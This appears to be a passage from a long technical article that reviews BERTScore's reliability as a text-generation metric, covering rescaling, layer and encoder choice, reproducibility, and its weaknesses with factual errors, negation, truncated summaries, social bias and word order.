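| F1 of rescaled precision and recall | 0.41 | 0.28 |

B is slightly ahead in the first two rows and far behind in the third. The software calculates F1 before rescaling it, as in the second row, so the order of the raw scores doesn't change. When all the scores fall in a band as narrow as 0.85 to 0.95, the harmonic mean is nearly the same as a plain average, so it barely penalises a candidate that does well on one measure and badly on the other.

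### RECOM: what wrong answers score

A rescaled score of 0 is the average for random pairs of web sentences. Unrelated texts in a particular test set may score higher than 0. *RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how much higher they score for open-ended questions.

Krishnappa and colleagues collected 15,000 questions posted on the Reddit forum r/AskReddit in September 2025. Five open models with 7 to 10 billion parameters answered each question, with instructions to use fewer than 50 words. The references were the Reddit replies posted directly under each question, with a median of 14 per question, and each answer received its highest BERTScore against any of them. The researchers dropped every question that any model had declined to answer, which left 11,528. To find the floor, meaning the score an answer gets against unrelated replies, they also scored each model's answers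 against the replies to a different question.

| Model | Average words per answer | Raw F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 0.866 | 0.266 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 0.864 | 0.254 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 0.856 | 0.211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 0.854 | 0.203 |
| Granite3.1-8B | 32.4 | 0.853 | 0.198 |
| Answers to the wrong question | | 0.842 | 0.138 |

On the raw scale, a real answer scores only 0.01 to 0.02 higher than an answer to a different question. Rescaling makes the gap easier to see, but the floor is 0.138 rather than 0, probably because BERTScore keeps the best of many replies and Reddit replies resemble one another more than random web sentences do. An answer to the wrong question still gets 50% to 70% of a real answer's rescaled score. Anyone who reports BERTScores can run the same check by shuffling the references and scoring again.

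Krishnappa and colleagues distinguish between two things people expect of a metric. Validity, in their terms, is how well it separates real answers from mismatched ones, and discriminative power is how well it separates better models from worse ones. They measure both with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation.

BERTScore precision had a validity of about 0.8. A simpler method, which takes the cosine between single vectors for each whole text, had a validity of about 2, but it gave all five models nearly the same score, with no d above 0.1. BERTScore precision seemed much better at separating the models, with a d of up to 0.63, but it ranked them almost exactly from the shortest answers to the longest. A short answer has fewer tokens that need a match, and it can nearly repeat a short reply. When Krishnappa and colleagues removed the effect of word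 count with a regression, the largest d fell from 0.63 to 0.09 for precision and from 0.53 to 0.11 for F1. MoverScore's largest d barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, though they averaged MoverScore over all the replies instead of keeping the best.

This is good evidence that the BERTScore ranking followed length, but weaker evidence that BERTScore missed real differences in quality. If the shorter answers were also better, the regression would have removed that difference too. There were no human ratings to check against, and judgments by three language models also differed little between the five models, so the five may be about equally good. Validity is also a weak test of quality, since an answer can be on topic and still be poor.

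### Choosing the layer

To choose which encoder layer BERTScore should use, Zhang and colleagues tried every layer of each encoder on WMT16 translations into English and kept the one whose F1 agreed best with human ratings of single sentences. For the Chinese encoder, they used English-to-Chinese data from WMT17. Middle layers generally did best, and agreement dropped sharply in the last few. They chose layer 9 of 12 for BERT-base, 18 of 24 for BERT-large and 17 of 24 for RoBERTa-large. XLNet-large, which has a different training objective, did best at layer 7 of 24.

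A likely reason for the drop is that the last layers specialise in the training task, which for BERT and RoBERTa is predicting hidden tokens. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of the same word in different sentences become less alike in higher layers. Some of this difference helps separate the two senses of "crane", but too much would make it harder to match a word with its counterpart in a differently built sentence.

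### Is BERTScore unsupervised?

BERTScore's settings depend partly on human ratings of quality, although people call it unsupervised because its encoder's weights were not trained on such ratings. Human ratings determined which layer of the encoder it uses. The maintainers also rely on them when recommending an encoder, comparing about 130 models by their correlation with the WMT16 ratings.

Using human ratings to pick one of 24 layers is a very weak form of supervision. It takes far less information from the ratings than training COMET or BLEURT does, since that training adjusts a whole network to fit them. Still, WMT16 is not a fully independent test of BERTScore, because BERTScore's designers picked its layer on that year's data. This applies to Chen and colleagues' finding that BERTScore was slightly ahead of MoverScore on WMT16. Results from WMT17 and WMT18 don't have this problem, at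 least for translations into English.

If its encoder has had extra training on MultiNLI, BERTScore is "unsupervised" only in the sense that it has had no training on quality ratings. The labels in that dataset also come from people, who decided whether one sentence follows from another. That is close to what a translation rater does when checking whether a candidate means the same as the reference. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the extra training raised MoverScore's average correlation by 0.025 on WMT15 and by 0.035 on WMT16, more than any gap they found there between metrics using the same plain BERT model.

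### How much the other settings matter

For translations into English, replacing BERT-base with the much larger RoBERTa-large makes a modest difference. Zhang and colleagues' segment-level Kendall correlations with human judgments, averaged over the seven languages in WMT18, are 0.353 with BERT-base and 0.364 with RoBERTa-large, both with idf weighting. Without it, RoBERTa-large gets 0.365. BLEU averages 0.234, so most of the gain over BLEU comes from using contextual embeddings at all.

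Chen and colleagues tested several other settings, mostly on MoverScore, with some comparisons for BERTScore:

- **Stopwords.** Some metrics ignore very common words such as "the" and "of". Chen and colleagues compared keeping these words with removing them according to three different lists. This choice had the largest effect of all, and removal mostly lowered agreement with human ratings. For MoverScore, the standard deviation across the four options was usually 2 to 4% of the average correlation. BERTScore was much more sensitive than that in English and Chinese. By default, it keeps the stopwords.
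- **Idf weighting.** Turning it off usually changed MoverScore's correlations by less than 5%, although on one set of German-to-English data they fell by more than 35%. BERTScore was less sensitive. The weights helped fairly reliably in English and less reliably in other languages.
- **Pieces of words.** Keeping all the pieces of a split word, keeping only the first or averaging them usually changed MoverScore's correlations by less than 2%, but in Turkish and Russian the variation averaged over 4%.

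Removing "the" and "of" may do so much harm because their vectors contain a good deal of information about the surrounding words, which the metric then loses. Ethayarajh found that such words have some of the most context-dependent vectors.

These effects are large enough to decide a comparison between metrics. The paper that introduced BaryScore, another metric based on BERT, gave MoverScore an average correlation of 0.644 on WMT16. Chen and colleagues got 0.685 using MoverScore's own settings, and in their rerun BaryScore, BERTScore and MoverScore were within 0.01 of one another. They found serious problems, such as undocumented text preparation or missing code, with three of the four metrics they tried to reproduce. For the fourth, BERTScore, their WMT18 results were within about 0.003 of the published ones for every language.

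### The settings code

Chen and colleagues say BERTScore is easier to reproduce partly because its designers publish a code identifying the settings. The software prints this code with every result. A code beginning with `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`, for example, means RoBERTa-large, layer 17 and no idf weighting. The rest gives the versions of the BERTScore package and of the library that runs the encoder (Hugging Face's transformers), and shows whether the scores are rescaled. On the package's PyPI page, *bert-score*, users are asked to report the code in their papers. On the package's example files, the same translations get an F1 of 0.959 without rescaling and 0.759 with it, so readers need to know the settings to interpret either number.

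The code includes the library version because an update can change the scores even when the user changes nothing else. An optional faster tokenizer also gives different scores because it splits some text differently. The code leaves out the number of references per input and anything the user did to the text beforehand.

Settings vary a good deal in practice. *RECOM* used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large instead of the default 17, so its raw scores aren't directly comparable with most others. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) used two encoders, a DeBERTa model for short explanations and a BART model for full peer reviews, some of which were too long for DeBERTa. Its two sets of BERTScores are therefore on different scales.

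### Which encoder to use now

The maintainers recommend DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, a later encoder with extra training on MultiNLI, because it has the highest correlation with human ratings among the models they tested. They suggest the smaller DeBERTa-large-MNLI for users who need more speed. But the default for English is still RoBERTa-large, which did worse than both in their tests. Other defaults include SciBERT for scientific English, separate BERT models for Chinese and Turkish, and multilingual BERT for most other languages.

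This advice is several years old. It is based on translations from 2016, and the latest version of the package, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), dates from February 2023.

Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test of other encoders in *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation*, using a French speech recognition dataset in which people chose the better of two automatic transcripts of the same speech. They calculated BERTScore at every layer of several encoders and several generative language models, including recent Qwen models, and counted how often the transcript people chose also scored higher. The best results came from Sentence-CamemBERT-large, a French encoder, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a generative model adapted to produce embeddings, both of which had extra training to represent the meaning of whole texts.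 The encoders did about as well as the best generative models despite being far smaller.

This extra training didn't always help, since the smaller Sentence-CamemBERT did worse than the ordinary CamemBERT of the same size. The best layer was often in the middle, but for several models it was the last, and Bañeras-Roux and colleagues concluded that there is no good way to predict it in advance. They compared the layers on the same human choices that they used to measure agreement, so the best results are probably a little too high.

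Choosing a layer for a new encoder therefore requires human ratings, and the BERTScore package includes a script for choosing one with the WMT16 data. Some newer models already have a suggested layer. LazerLambda's *Modern BERTScore for Fast Inference*, a reimplementation advertised as faster, supports ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and uses layer 19 of the large version. It gives no figures for agreement with human ratings.

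## Which errors does it notice, and which does it miss?

Zhang and colleagues included some of BERTScore's failures in their own paper. Among the 560 German-to-English pairs that include the Kingfisher translation, they looked for pairs with very different ranks by human ratings, BERTScore F1 and BLEU. BERTScore and the human raters disagreed strongly about these five, where rank 1 would be the most similar pair:

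| Reference | Candidate | Raters' rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… the lack of knowledge of the German language" | "… a lack of knowledge of English" | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| "On Monday night Hungary closed its 175 km long border …" | "Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its 175 km long border …" | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| "His car was still running in the driveway" | "His car was still in the driveway" | 299 | 49 | 71 |
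| "One was a man of about 5ft 11in tall" | "One of the men was about 1,80 metres in size" | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| "Currently the majority of staff are men" | "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" | 77 | 525 | 553 |

The candidates about English, Tuesday and the car all contain errors, and BERTScore ranks all three much too high. Raters put the "English" translation third from the bottom, while BERTScore put it in the top quarter. BERTScore also ranks near the bottom the two candidates that have roughly the right meaning in different words. A height of 5ft 11in is 1.80 metres, but BERTScore doesn't convert units. BLEU makes similar mistakes and ranks the Tuesday translation even higher.

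Zhang and colleagues concluded that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors. They chose their example pairs because the ranks differed so much, so the examples don't show how often BERTScore misses such errors.

### Why a wrong word costs so little

BERTScore is an average over tokens, so one bad match has little effect in a long sentence. Suppose a candidate copies a reference of n tokens except for one wrong word, and the best match for that word has a cosine of s. Precision and recall then both fall by about

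(1 − s) / n

The drop is small if the sentence is long or if s is high. Unfortunately, s is often high for serious mistakes, because pairs like "Monday" and "Tuesday" or "German" and "English" fit the same contexts, just as near-synonyms like "imported" and "foreign" do.

BERTScore can give a wrong candidate a higher score than a correct one, as an example with invented cosines shows. If one wrong word in a 20-token sentence has a cosine of 0.90 with the reference word, it lowers the score by 0.10 / 20 = 0.005. A correct paraphrase that replaces six words with synonyms, each with a cosine of 0.92, loses 6 × 0.08 / 20 = 0.024, almost five times as much.

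A wrong word also changes the vectors of the words around it, which can add to the drop in score. Idf weighting gives "Tuesday" more weight than "the", but it isn't a reliable remedy because it also gives more weight to the harmless synonyms in a paraphrase.

### Errors and differences in style

Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, set three conditions for a good metric:

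- Two correct translations of the same sentence should score close to 1 when compared with each other.
- A translation with errors should score lower than a correct one.
- Among translations with errors, worse ones should score lower.

The first test used TQ-AutoTest, a set of German sentences that each test a particular point of grammar or vocabulary, with correct and incorrect English translations. One correct translation served as the reference. BERTScore passed if it scored the other correct translation higher than every incorrect one, which it did for 75.5% of the sentences. BLEU passed for 36.2%. Since 71% of the sentences had two incorrect translations, random scores would pass about 38% of the time, so BLEU did no better than chance.

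BERTScore got every example right for ambiguous words and for multi-word expressions, where a mistake usually puts an obviously wrong word into the sentence. It got only 42.9% right for function words (such as "of" and "not") and 40% for punctuation. In one function-word example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?" and the other correct translation is "You're crazy, right?". One of the incorrect translations, "You're crazy, are not you?", shares more words with the reference than the correct one.

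The figures for individual categories are very rough because Hanna and Bojar kept categories with as few as five examples. A figure of 42.9%, for instance, could be 3 out of 7.

One revealing test used PE2rr, a dataset with three English versions of each German sentence: a machine translation, an editor's correction of it, and an independent human translation. In one example, the machine wrote "Women in Burkina Faso are branded as witches, usually some common social features". The editor added "who" before "are" and "have" after "usually". The independent translation is "Women declared as witches in Burkina Faso usually have several common characteristics".

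Hanna and Bojar ran the test in two ways. In the easy setting, the independent translation is the reference, and the metric has to score the corrected machine translation above the uncorrected one. In the hard setting, the corrected machine translation is the reference, and the metric has to score the independent translation above the uncorrected machine translation. They counted how often BERTScore got this right for sentences with each type of error:

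| Error in the machine translation | Sentences | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | 171 | 98.2% | 46.2% |
| Missing word | 164 | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong inflection | 72 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 55 | 100% | 72.7% |

In the hard setting, BERTScore did no better than chance on every error category except untranslated words. BLEU did far worse, scoring below 13% in every category.

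The Burkina Faso sentence shows why this happens. When the corrected version is the reference, almost every word of the faulty translation also appears in the reference, so precision is high, and recall is lower only because "who" and "have" are missing. The independent translation is correct, but it has imperfect matches for "declared", "several" and "characteristics". The faulty translation can therefore score higher because it resembles the reference. Outside an experiment, anyone who creates references by correcting one system's output gives that system the same advantage over its competitors.

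Style can have a large effect on the score. In PE2rr, pairs of different but correct translations averaged only 0.587 after rescaling, far below the 1 that Hanna and Bojar's first condition requires. By contrast, sentences with five grammatical errors averaged 0.812 when the reference was another correction of the same original sentence.

That last figure comes from a test with essays by non-native English speakers, which several annotators had corrected independently. Hanna and Bojar used one annotator's version as the reference. The candidates were another annotator's version, either fully corrected or with one to five errors left in. The faulty sentences had lower average scores than the corrected ones, as they should:

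| Errors left in | Faulty version | Fully corrected version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.850 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.812 | 0.821 | 0.009 |

Hanna and Bojar also took this as evidence that BERTScore gives lower scores to sentences with more errors. The table doesn't support that very well. From one error to five, the scores of the faulty versions fall, but the scores of the corrected versions fall by the same amount, because annotators disagree more about sentences that need many corrections.

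Hanna and Bojar suggest that BERTScore may be better at comparing very different systems than closely related ones. But BERTScore did extremely well in their own easy setting, where the two candidates differed only in the editor's corrections. The greater risk is that one candidate happens to be closer to the reference in style.

### DEMETR: the right order, but a small drop

In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested single errors on a much larger scale. They translated 1,000 sentences from ten languages into English, mostly with Google Translate, and fixed any serious mistakes. Then they made copies with one thing wrong, such as a changed number or a missing noun, and checked them by hand. This produced about 31,000 minimal pairs, each made up of a translation and its altered copy, covering 35 types of change.

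Each test pair consists of a text and a copy of it with an error added. A metric gets the pair right if it scores the copy lower than the original when comparing each with a human reference. BERTScore, using RoBERTa-large, was right 98.1% of the time, and BLEU was right 78.7% of the time. The best metric, PRISM, which uses a paraphrasing model, reached 98.9%.

This seems to contradict the finding that BERTScore has trouble with factual errors. But Karpinska and colleagues also measured how far each error lowers the score. They divided the drop by the largest drop they could expect, the one from replacing the whole translation with an empty text:

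z = (score of original − score with error) / (score of original − score of empty text)

A full stop serves as the empty text because most metrics don't accept a blank. If the original scores 0.95 and the full stop scores 0.80, a ratio of 0.10 means that the error lowers the score by 0.015.

A wrong number, such as a date, lowers BERTScore much less than a lack of capital letters does. The average ratio was 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a pronoun of the wrong gender, both of which Karpinska and colleagues class as critical errors. It was 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case, which they class as minor, and 0.26 for adding spaces around punctuation.

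The likely reason is the number of tokens that change. RoBERTa distinguishes upper and lower case, so lowercasing "U.S. citizens in the Middle East" changes several tokens. Changing 1979 to 1997 affects one number, and the result is still a plausible year.

Both results can be true because accuracy depends only on which text scores higher. The texts in a minimal pair differ only in the error, so even a tiny drop in score ranks them correctly. Two real candidates usually also differ in many harmless ways, and these differences can easily affect the score more than the error does.

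Karpinska and colleagues also published t-tests, which make it possible to compare each drop with the normal variation in scores from sentence to sentence. The last column gives the size of each drop as Cohen's d:

| Error | Pairs in the right order | Size of drop (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One word left untranslated | 99.8% | 1.64 |
| Wrong name | 99.1% | 1.37 |
| Last word repeated four times | 99.9% | 1.02 |
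| Negation added or removed | 99.6% | 0.70 |
| Word replaced with its opposite | 98.3% | 0.52 |
| Pronoun of the wrong gender | 99.1% | 0.26 |
| Wrong number | 98.9% | 0.15 |

For each of the seven errors, BERTScore scores the correct text above the text with the error at least 98% of the time, but some errors lower the score about ten times as much as others. A wrong number lowers it by only 0.15 standard deviations, so someone who checks only the translations with low BERTScores would miss most of the wrong numbers. But when two versions of a translation differ only in one number, the correct one nearly always scores higher.

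BERTScore detects wrong names much better than wrong numbers, perhaps because a name is often several tokens long, as in the test pair that replaces "Stephen Colbert" with "John Oliver". The drop in score for repeated words must come from the vectors, since the matching doesn't penalise repetition.

The test is limited to translations into English. The sentences are 15 to 25 words long, and most come from news or informational texts. One wrong word would have more weight in a shorter sentence.

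### Negation and opposites

A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, cite an Arabic tweet that ended "may God not forgive you", which Twitter's translation tool turned into "may God forgive you".

Researchers edited 100 English restaurant reviews to test how metrics respond to reversed sentiment. For example, they changed "the staff was so horrible to us" to "so nice to us", which reverses the opinion, and to "so horrible to him", which doesn't. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most 3 points for each of the three metrics. In another review, changing "the best" pizza to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, and changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.90.

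Saadany and Orăsan blame the vectors, which are close together for opposites such as "great" and "terrible". The comparison is a little unfair, though, because a metric of general quality should also penalise "horrible to him" as a mistranslation of "horrible to us", even if it keeps the sentiment.

Their real tweets include a clearer failure. BERTScore gave 0.89 to a translation that expressed "anger" where the reference had "happiness", but 0.52 to an acceptable translation of another tweet, with "My love is like clouds" for "Sweetie like clouds". These are only two examples, and BERTScore did better on average. The researchers also translated 1,400 English tweets into four other languages and back, then scored the results. BERTScore's average fell steadily as the number of sentiment errors rose, while METEOR's hardly changed.

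The evidence on negation is also mixed. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review earlier work and conclude that metrics built on BERT are insensitive to negation. One reason to expect this is that BERT itself handles "not" badly. In a test by Allyson Ettinger, it predicted the same missing word for sentences like "a robin is a ___" and "a robin is not a ___". Another study in the review found that BERTScore gave high scores to negated sentences, but the study used only 20 pairs.

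Anschütz and colleagues also cite DEMETR as evidence that metrics struggle to detect negation. BERTScore did detect it there, scoring the translation above its negated version in 99.6% of pairs, but the score fell by only 0.70 standard deviations. That was still a larger drop than for opposites or wrong numbers. It may be acceptable for a general measure of translation quality, but it is much too small for checking facts, where a sentence and its negation can't both be right.

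As a remedy, Anschütz and colleagues built a dataset of 68,780 sentence pairs called CANNOT. Half of the pairs are a sentence and its negation, with a target score of 0, and half are paraphrases, with a target score of 1. They used it, along with human ratings from WMT, to train two new metrics. NegBLEURT is a version of the trained metric BLEURT, and NegMPNet compares single vectors for whole sentences. On DEMETR's sensitivity ratio, both react much more strongly to negation than comparable metrics without this training:

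| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The training helps with negation and opposites but does little for numbers. NegBLEURT is less sensitive to gender than BLEURT-20, which may be partly because it started from a much smaller BLEURT model. NegMPNet also did worse on a set of search tasks than the model it started from, with an average score of 36.1 compared with 43.1.

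Neither metric fixes BERTScore, which has no training step in which to learn that "not" matters. A user can only change the encoder. An encoder with extra training on MultiNLI might do better than plain RoBERTa-large in the DEMETR tests, because MultiNLI includes pairs of sentences that contradict each other.

### Summaries that stop early

A candidate can also fail by leaving things out. He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged good texts in many ways and checked whether each metric's score fell as the damage increased. BERTScore passed most of these tests but failed an omission test that should have been easy.

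For this test, He and colleagues used 100 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. The candidates were the dataset's own summaries, typically three sentences long, and the references were ten other human summaries of each article. The researchers cut more and more text from the end of each candidate. BERTScore recall fell, as it should, but precision rose, and F1 didn't go down.

He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning. The opening sentence usually reports the main event, while later sentences contain details that vary from writer to writer. Cutting the end therefore removes the words that match worst and raises the average match of the rest.

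Some invented numbers show how F1 can hide the loss. The last column combines precision and recall with METEOR's formula, which favours recall:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 | METEOR's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| First two | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.885 | 0.873 |
| First one only | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.884 | 0.857 |

Both shortened summaries score slightly higher on F1 than the complete one. When recall is given more weight, the score falls with each cut. He et al. therefore recommend either reporting precision, recall and F1 together or giving recall more weight than precision.

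Recall alone failed a test in which the candidate copied the source text. A copy of a whole article is a useless summary, but it contains a good match for almost every word of the reference. Precision should detect this kind of padding.

BERTScore did notice truncation in single translated sentences from WMT. The candidate and reference differed by only a few words, so every part of the candidate had a good match in the reference, and any cut clearly lowered the score.

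He et al. warn against choosing a metric by these tests alone. BLEU passed all of their translation tests, although its scores match human ratings less closely than those of metrics based on language models. Because the errors are artificial, the tests show which errors a metric can miss but not how often real systems make them.

### Social bias

BERTScore can also respond to differences that shouldn't affect the score. *BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) examines whether metrics favour texts that fit social stereotypes. In one example, the reference is a sentence about a carpenter who made a desk for "the clerk", and it ends with "because the clerk needed a desk". One candidate has "she" in place of the second "the clerk", and the other has "he". The reference doesn't indicate the clerk's gender, so a fair metric would give both the same score. On a scale from 0 (the lowest score in the dataset)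 to 100 (the highest), BERTScore gave the candidate with "she" 70 and the one with "he" 39.

The researchers built similar pairs for six attributes. They measured bias as the average absolute difference between the two scores on the same 0-to-100 scale:

| Attribute | Pairs | BLEU | BERTScore (RoBERTa-large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 179 | 0.19 | 2.59 |
| Gender | 396 | 0.10 | 6.99 |
| Religion | 105 | 0.61 | 4.63 |
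| Physical appearance | 62 | 0.94 | 7.94 |
| Age | 71 | 2.35 | 8.23 |
| Socioeconomic status | 130 | 2.79 | 7.40 |

BERTScore is more biased than BLEU on every attribute. BLEU does well on gender largely because it can't match "she" or "he" to "the clerk", so it penalizes both equally. BLEURT is much more biased on gender than BERTScore, at 27. The researchers suspect its training on human ratings added to the bias already in its encoder.

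The cause is easiest to see in the researchers' plot of MoverScore's matches for one sentence. "She" matched "nurse" in the reference, while "he" matched only "the". An encoder learns from text in which nurses are more often women, so its vector for "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "he". BERTScore compares the same kind of vectors, so it could show the same effect.

An absolute difference counts any preference as bias, including a preference for the candidate that contradicts the stereotype. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that a metric that favoured each side half the time would still treat individual texts unfairly. They also tried a measure in which opposite preferences cancel out. BERTScore's gender bias figure then fell from 6.99 to 4.43, not to zero, so the differences are more than random noise.

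It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary use. People seldom write "the clerk" twice in one sentence, and if the reference used a pronoun, one of the two candidates would be wrong. The risk is greatest when the source doesn't specify gender and the reference avoids stating it. A developer who used BERTScore to choose between systems could then favour the one that guesses gender by stereotype.

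The remedies for bias work on BERTScore itself, unlike those for negation. The researchers replaced BERT-large with a version trained on text in which gendered words had been swapped, so that "he" and "she" appeared in more similar contexts. BERTScore's gender bias fell from 4.39 to 2.09, while its average correlation with human ratings of WMT20 translations hardly changed, going from 0.796 to 0.794.

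They also tried adapters, small extra layers that they trained while leaving the original encoder unchanged. They trained the adapters so that a sentence with "he" and the same sentence with "she" would get equal scores against a neutral reference, and other scores would stay the same. With BERT-base, the bias fell from 8.73 to 4.21, again with almost no change in the correlation on WMT20. The researchers tried this only for gender. Such training might also make BERTScore less sensitive to wrong pronouns, which already had one of the smallest effects of any critical error in DEMETR.

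## Does it capture word order and distant dependencies?

Most of the errors described so far change, add or remove a word. A candidate can also have all the right words in the wrong order. Zhang and colleagues expected BERTScore to handle such cases better than BLEU. Their argument has three steps:

1. BLEU compares only short runs of words, so it barely penalises "B because A" in place of "A because B".
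2. An encoder computes each token's vector from the whole text, so the vectors contain information about word order and distant words.
3. BERTScore compares these vectors, so its scores also depend on word order and distant words.

The first two steps are broadly right. The third is doubtful, because BERTScore reduces each pair of vectors to a single cosine and keeps only the highest one for each token.

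### Why the matching ignores order

BERTScore's matching ignores position, so reordering the candidate's tokens changes the score only if it changes their vectors. Context-free vectors, such as those from word2vec, stay the same in any order. With them, any rearrangement of the reference scores exactly 1, because every token has an exact copy in the other text. This is also true with idf weighting, which gives a token the same weight wherever it appears.

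Contextual embeddings can lower the score, but only as far as the vectors change. Suppose the reference is "from Boston to Miami" and the candidate is "from Miami to Boston". Boston is the starting point in one and the destination in the other, so its two vectors differ somewhat. With invented cosines, the table might look like this:

| Reference token | from | Miami | to | Boston | Best in row |
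|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Boston | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| to | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Miami | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.93 |

Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.95. A correct paraphrase, "leaving Boston for Miami", has an F1 of 0.885 if "leaving" matches "from" at 0.75, "for" matches "to" at 0.85, and the two cities match their copies at 0.97. The candidate that reverses the direction of travel therefore scores higher than the correct paraphrase.

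When a candidate rearranges the words of the reference, its F1 is at least the average cosine similarity between each token and its copy in the reference. Each token's best match scores at least as high as its copy, so precision and recall are both at least that average, and F1 lies between them. BERTScore can therefore score a meaning-changing swap below a faithful paraphrase only if the encoder places the vectors of identical words further apart than those of near-synonyms.

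Greedy matching also limits how much a better encoder could help. If an encoder represented the role of "starting point" so strongly that "Boston" in the reference was more similar to "Miami" in the candidate (0.96) than to "Boston" in the candidate, BERTScore would match "Boston" with "Miami", and the score would go up.

### How order gets into the vectors

A token's contextual vector does not necessarily reflect word order. Self-attention mixes the vectors of all the tokens in a text, but does not by itself account for their order. Without information about position, each word would get the same vector in "the dog chased the cat" as in "the cat chased the dog", and BERTScore would give the pair a perfect score. BERT and RoBERTa therefore learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's vector before the first layer.

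Much of the benefit of contextual embeddings doesn't depend on word order, though. The word "marsh" anywhere in a sentence helps show that "crane" means the bird. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues say that contextual embeddings are trained to capture ordering effectively, but when they compare BERTScore with earlier metrics, they say only that the embeddings "potentially capture sequence information".

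"BERTScore: Evaluating Text Generation with BERT" also counts BERTScore's tolerance of some changes in word order as a strength. In the German-to-English data, one reference is "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs" and the candidate is "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000". Human raters ranked this pair 119th of 560 for similarity. BERTScore ranked it 39th, and BLEU ranked it 441st, which is much too low given that the change left the meaning intact.

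A good metric should penalise a change of word order only when the meaning changes too. "To Miami from Boston" means the same as "from Boston to Miami", but "from Miami to Boston" doesn't.

### Word-swapped questions

Zhang and colleagues tested this with PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling), a dataset of sentence pairs made by swapping words. A pair might be "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". Labels show which pairs are paraphrases. They used 667 pairs based on questions from the website Quora. For comparison, they used 5,000 ordinary pairs of Quora questions, in which the non-paraphrases are related but different questions.

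The first question in each pair served as the reference and the second as the candidate. A good metric should give paraphrase pairs higher scores than non-paraphrase pairs. The results are areas under the ROC curve (AUCs), which give the probability that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

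| Metric | Ordinary pairs | Word-swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| chrF++ | 0.577 | 0.608 |
| EED | 0.743 | 0.611 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERTScore F1 with idf | 0.777 | 0.693 |

BERTScore has the highest AUC on the word-swapped pairs, while BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L are close to chance. ROUGE-L is very sensitive to word order, but this doesn't help much if paraphrases also reorder words.

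With 667 pairs, an AUC of about 0.69 has a standard error of at least 0.02, so BERTScore is clearly better than both chance and BLEU. Since the matching ignores position, BERTScore's vectors must contain some usable information about word order. But it still scores a non-paraphrase above a paraphrase almost a third of the time.

The lead over CharacTER is much less secure, because it is only 0.035, or 0.043 with idf weighting, and Zhang and colleagues give no significance test for it. CharacTER counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other, mostly at the level of characters, and has no information about meaning. Its score of 0.650 suggests that the amount of rearrangement alone does much to distinguish the two kinds of pair. BERTScore may also be picking up the amount of rearrangement, if words that move further have vectors that change more.

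Zhang and colleagues also say that BERTScore is more robust than the other metrics because its performance drops only slightly between the two datasets. Its performance drops much less than BLEU's, but its fall of 0.076 is larger than CharacTER's 0.048, and chrF++, which compares runs of characters and words, improves. BERTScore does stand out for how well it performs on the harder pairs.

BERT can learn to use word order much better than BERTScore does, at least when it has labelled examples and can process both questions in a pair together. A BERT classifier trained on ordinary question pairs scored 0.963 on such pairs but only 0.351 on the word-swapped ones. This is worse than guessing, probably because the classifier had learned to treat shared words as a sign of a paraphrase. When its training also included word-swapped pairs, it scored 0.831 on them.

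PAWS tests word order in single questions, so it gives little evidence about distant dependencies. It also doesn't test the swap of cause and effect that Zhang and colleagues used to introduce the problem. In "B because A", most words keep the neighbours they had in "A because B", so the score would fall much only if the encoder changed the vectors throughout both clauses to reflect which one is the cause.

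### Shuffled sentences and misplaced words

BERTScore's scores drop sharply when all the words of a sentence are shuffled. Shuffling is one of the 35 changes in DEMETR, the set of translations with single errors, and it produces sentences such as one that begins "Pets urine in of and acid were both died melamine". BERTScore gave every shuffled translation a lower score than the original, and Karpinska and colleagues list shuffling among the errors that lower its score the most.

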